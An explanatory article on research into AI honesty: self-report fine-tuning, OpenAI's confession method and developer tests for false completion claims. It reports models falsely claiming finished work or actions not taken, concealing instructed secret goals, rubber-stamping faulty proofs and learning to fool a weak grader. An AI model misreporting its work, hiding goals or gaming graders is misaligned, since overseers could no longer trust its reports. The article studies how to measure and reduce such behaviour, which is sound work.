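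Training may partly explain false reports. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, a model may score lower for disclosing a gap than for hiding it. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did the work they reported, and so never learned to distinguish finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. The study didn't test either explanation.

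*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) describes self-report fine-tuning, a method meant to train models to report honestly. The researchers wrote 385 factual questions and made two short conversations from each, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers incorrectly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations.

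The researchers then tested the model on quite different tasks. They gave it a hidden instruction to pursue a secret goal, such as booking flights only on one airline, and to keep the goal confidential. After the task, they asked it to choose between saying it had hidden goals and saying it didn't. The untrained model always denied having one, so its F1 for detecting hidden goals was 0. After the training, F1 was 0.98, and the model almost never claimed to have a secret goal when it didn't.

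When the researchers asked what its secret goal was, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none. The training worked less well when they asked whether the model was causing harm. It also didn't stop the model from pursuing the secret goals, and it lowered the rate at which the model followed the developer's instructions when they conflicted with the user's from 72% to 61%.

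This result is striking for so little training, but the goals were written in instructions the model could read, so it only had to disclose them. An agent that reports on unfinished work must also keep track of what it did.

### Why a model can't admit an error it doesn't recognize

Li and colleagues also tested what the training teaches. They chose questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed those answers. When they trained a copy of the model to admit that the answers were false, most of the improvement in admitting secret goals disappeared. Another copy, trained to declare its wrong answers true, showed much of the improvement.

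The method therefore seems to work by teaching the model to report what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. Even a perfectly honest model would defend a wrong answer that it believed was right.

In the proof reviews by Smyth and colleagues, some models that approved a defective proof had restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change. They also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The models may have recognized a familiar argument and described the version they expected. Training them to be more honest might not make them read the proof more carefully.

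The same limit applies to lists. A model that never learned about a particular footbridge can't report leaving it off a list of bridges, though it can honestly report including every bridge it did learn about. It can also report that it didn't search the city's register or that its list of footbridges may be incomplete. Honesty training is therefore more likely to help with skipped steps and uncertainty than with omissions the model can't detect.

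### Confessions

OpenAI has tested a method that separates the reward for honesty from the reward for a good answer. In ordinary training, one score combines correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities, so a model may score better by hiding a fault. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, which a separate grader scores only for honesty. Admitting a fault in the confession doesn't lower the reward for the main answer.

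The request for a confession comes after the main answer. The model then does three things:

1. It lists every instruction and goal that the answer should have met, including unstated ones.
2. It judges whether the answer met each one and gives evidence.
3. It lists any uncertainties and difficult judgment calls.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" after an 11-word sentence. In its confession, it wrote that it had tried to follow the pattern but failed.

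OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior, such as breaking instructions or exploiting a flaw in the grading. There are four possible results:

| | Model confesses | Model doesn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Model followed the instructions | False positive | True negative |
| Model broke the instructions | True positive | False negative |

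Averaged over the tests, false negatives made up 4.4% of cases. It would be easy to read this as meaning that the model hid 4.4% of its failures, but it is the chance that the model both failed and didn't confess. The share of failures that went unreported depends on how often the model failed:

share of failures not confessed = 4.4% / failure rate

Suppose the model failed in 20% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, it would fail in 200 and leave 44 of them out of its confessions, so 22% of its failures would go unreported. Other failure rates give very different results:

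| Assumed failure rate | Failures in 1,000 cases | Not confessed | Share of failures not confessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| 10% | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| 20% | 200 | 44 | 22% |
| 50% | 500 | 44 | 8.8% |

OpenAI chose tests that were likely to make the model fail, so a high failure rate is more plausible than a low one. To decide whether to trust a confession, a tester still needs both the confession rate among actual failures and the rate of false confessions.

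According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its own mistake. Self-report fine-tuning has the same limit.

### Whether confession training makes models more honest

The 4.4% figure also doesn't show how much the training helped. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and the tests were designed to provoke bad answers, not false confessions. The training may have made the confessions more thorough without making the model more likely to admit something it would otherwise have hidden. More thorough confessions would still help find mistakes, but they would be weaker evidence that the model would be honest when it had an incentive not to be.

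A better test would use situations where the untrained model gives false confessions, then check whether training corrects them. It could also compare the special confession request with an ordinary follow-up question to see whether the separate output makes a difference.

One of OpenAI's experiments comes closer to this. The researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate and by the end disclosed nearly all of its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces a grader. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept with limited training, and the explanation may not hold when a false account ("I read all 20 files") is as easy to write as a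 true one ("I read 15 of the 20 files").

### What developers measure

Developers have started to test their models for false reports before release. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors in its coding traffic. The companies tested their own models, and two companies' scores are comparable only if they count the same kinds of cases.

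OpenAI has also changed its training to address the problem. Its earlier model o3 sometimes claimed actions it hadn't taken, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, yet when their file reviews were incomplete, they claimed the review was complete in 48.4% of cases and were misleading in 93.6%.

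These results suggest that learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a long one, so developers probably need to test for both. The results don't prove that the training failed, since there are no scores for o3 on the same reviews.

Yang and colleagues propose a way to test reporting separately from the work. A tester would write three reports on the same work: one that overstates what the agent did, one that is accurate, and one so cautious that it leaves out real progress. A good measure of honesty should give the accurate report the highest score. If it penalized only false claims, the overcautious report would score just as well, and a model trained on that measure could learn to report as little as possible.
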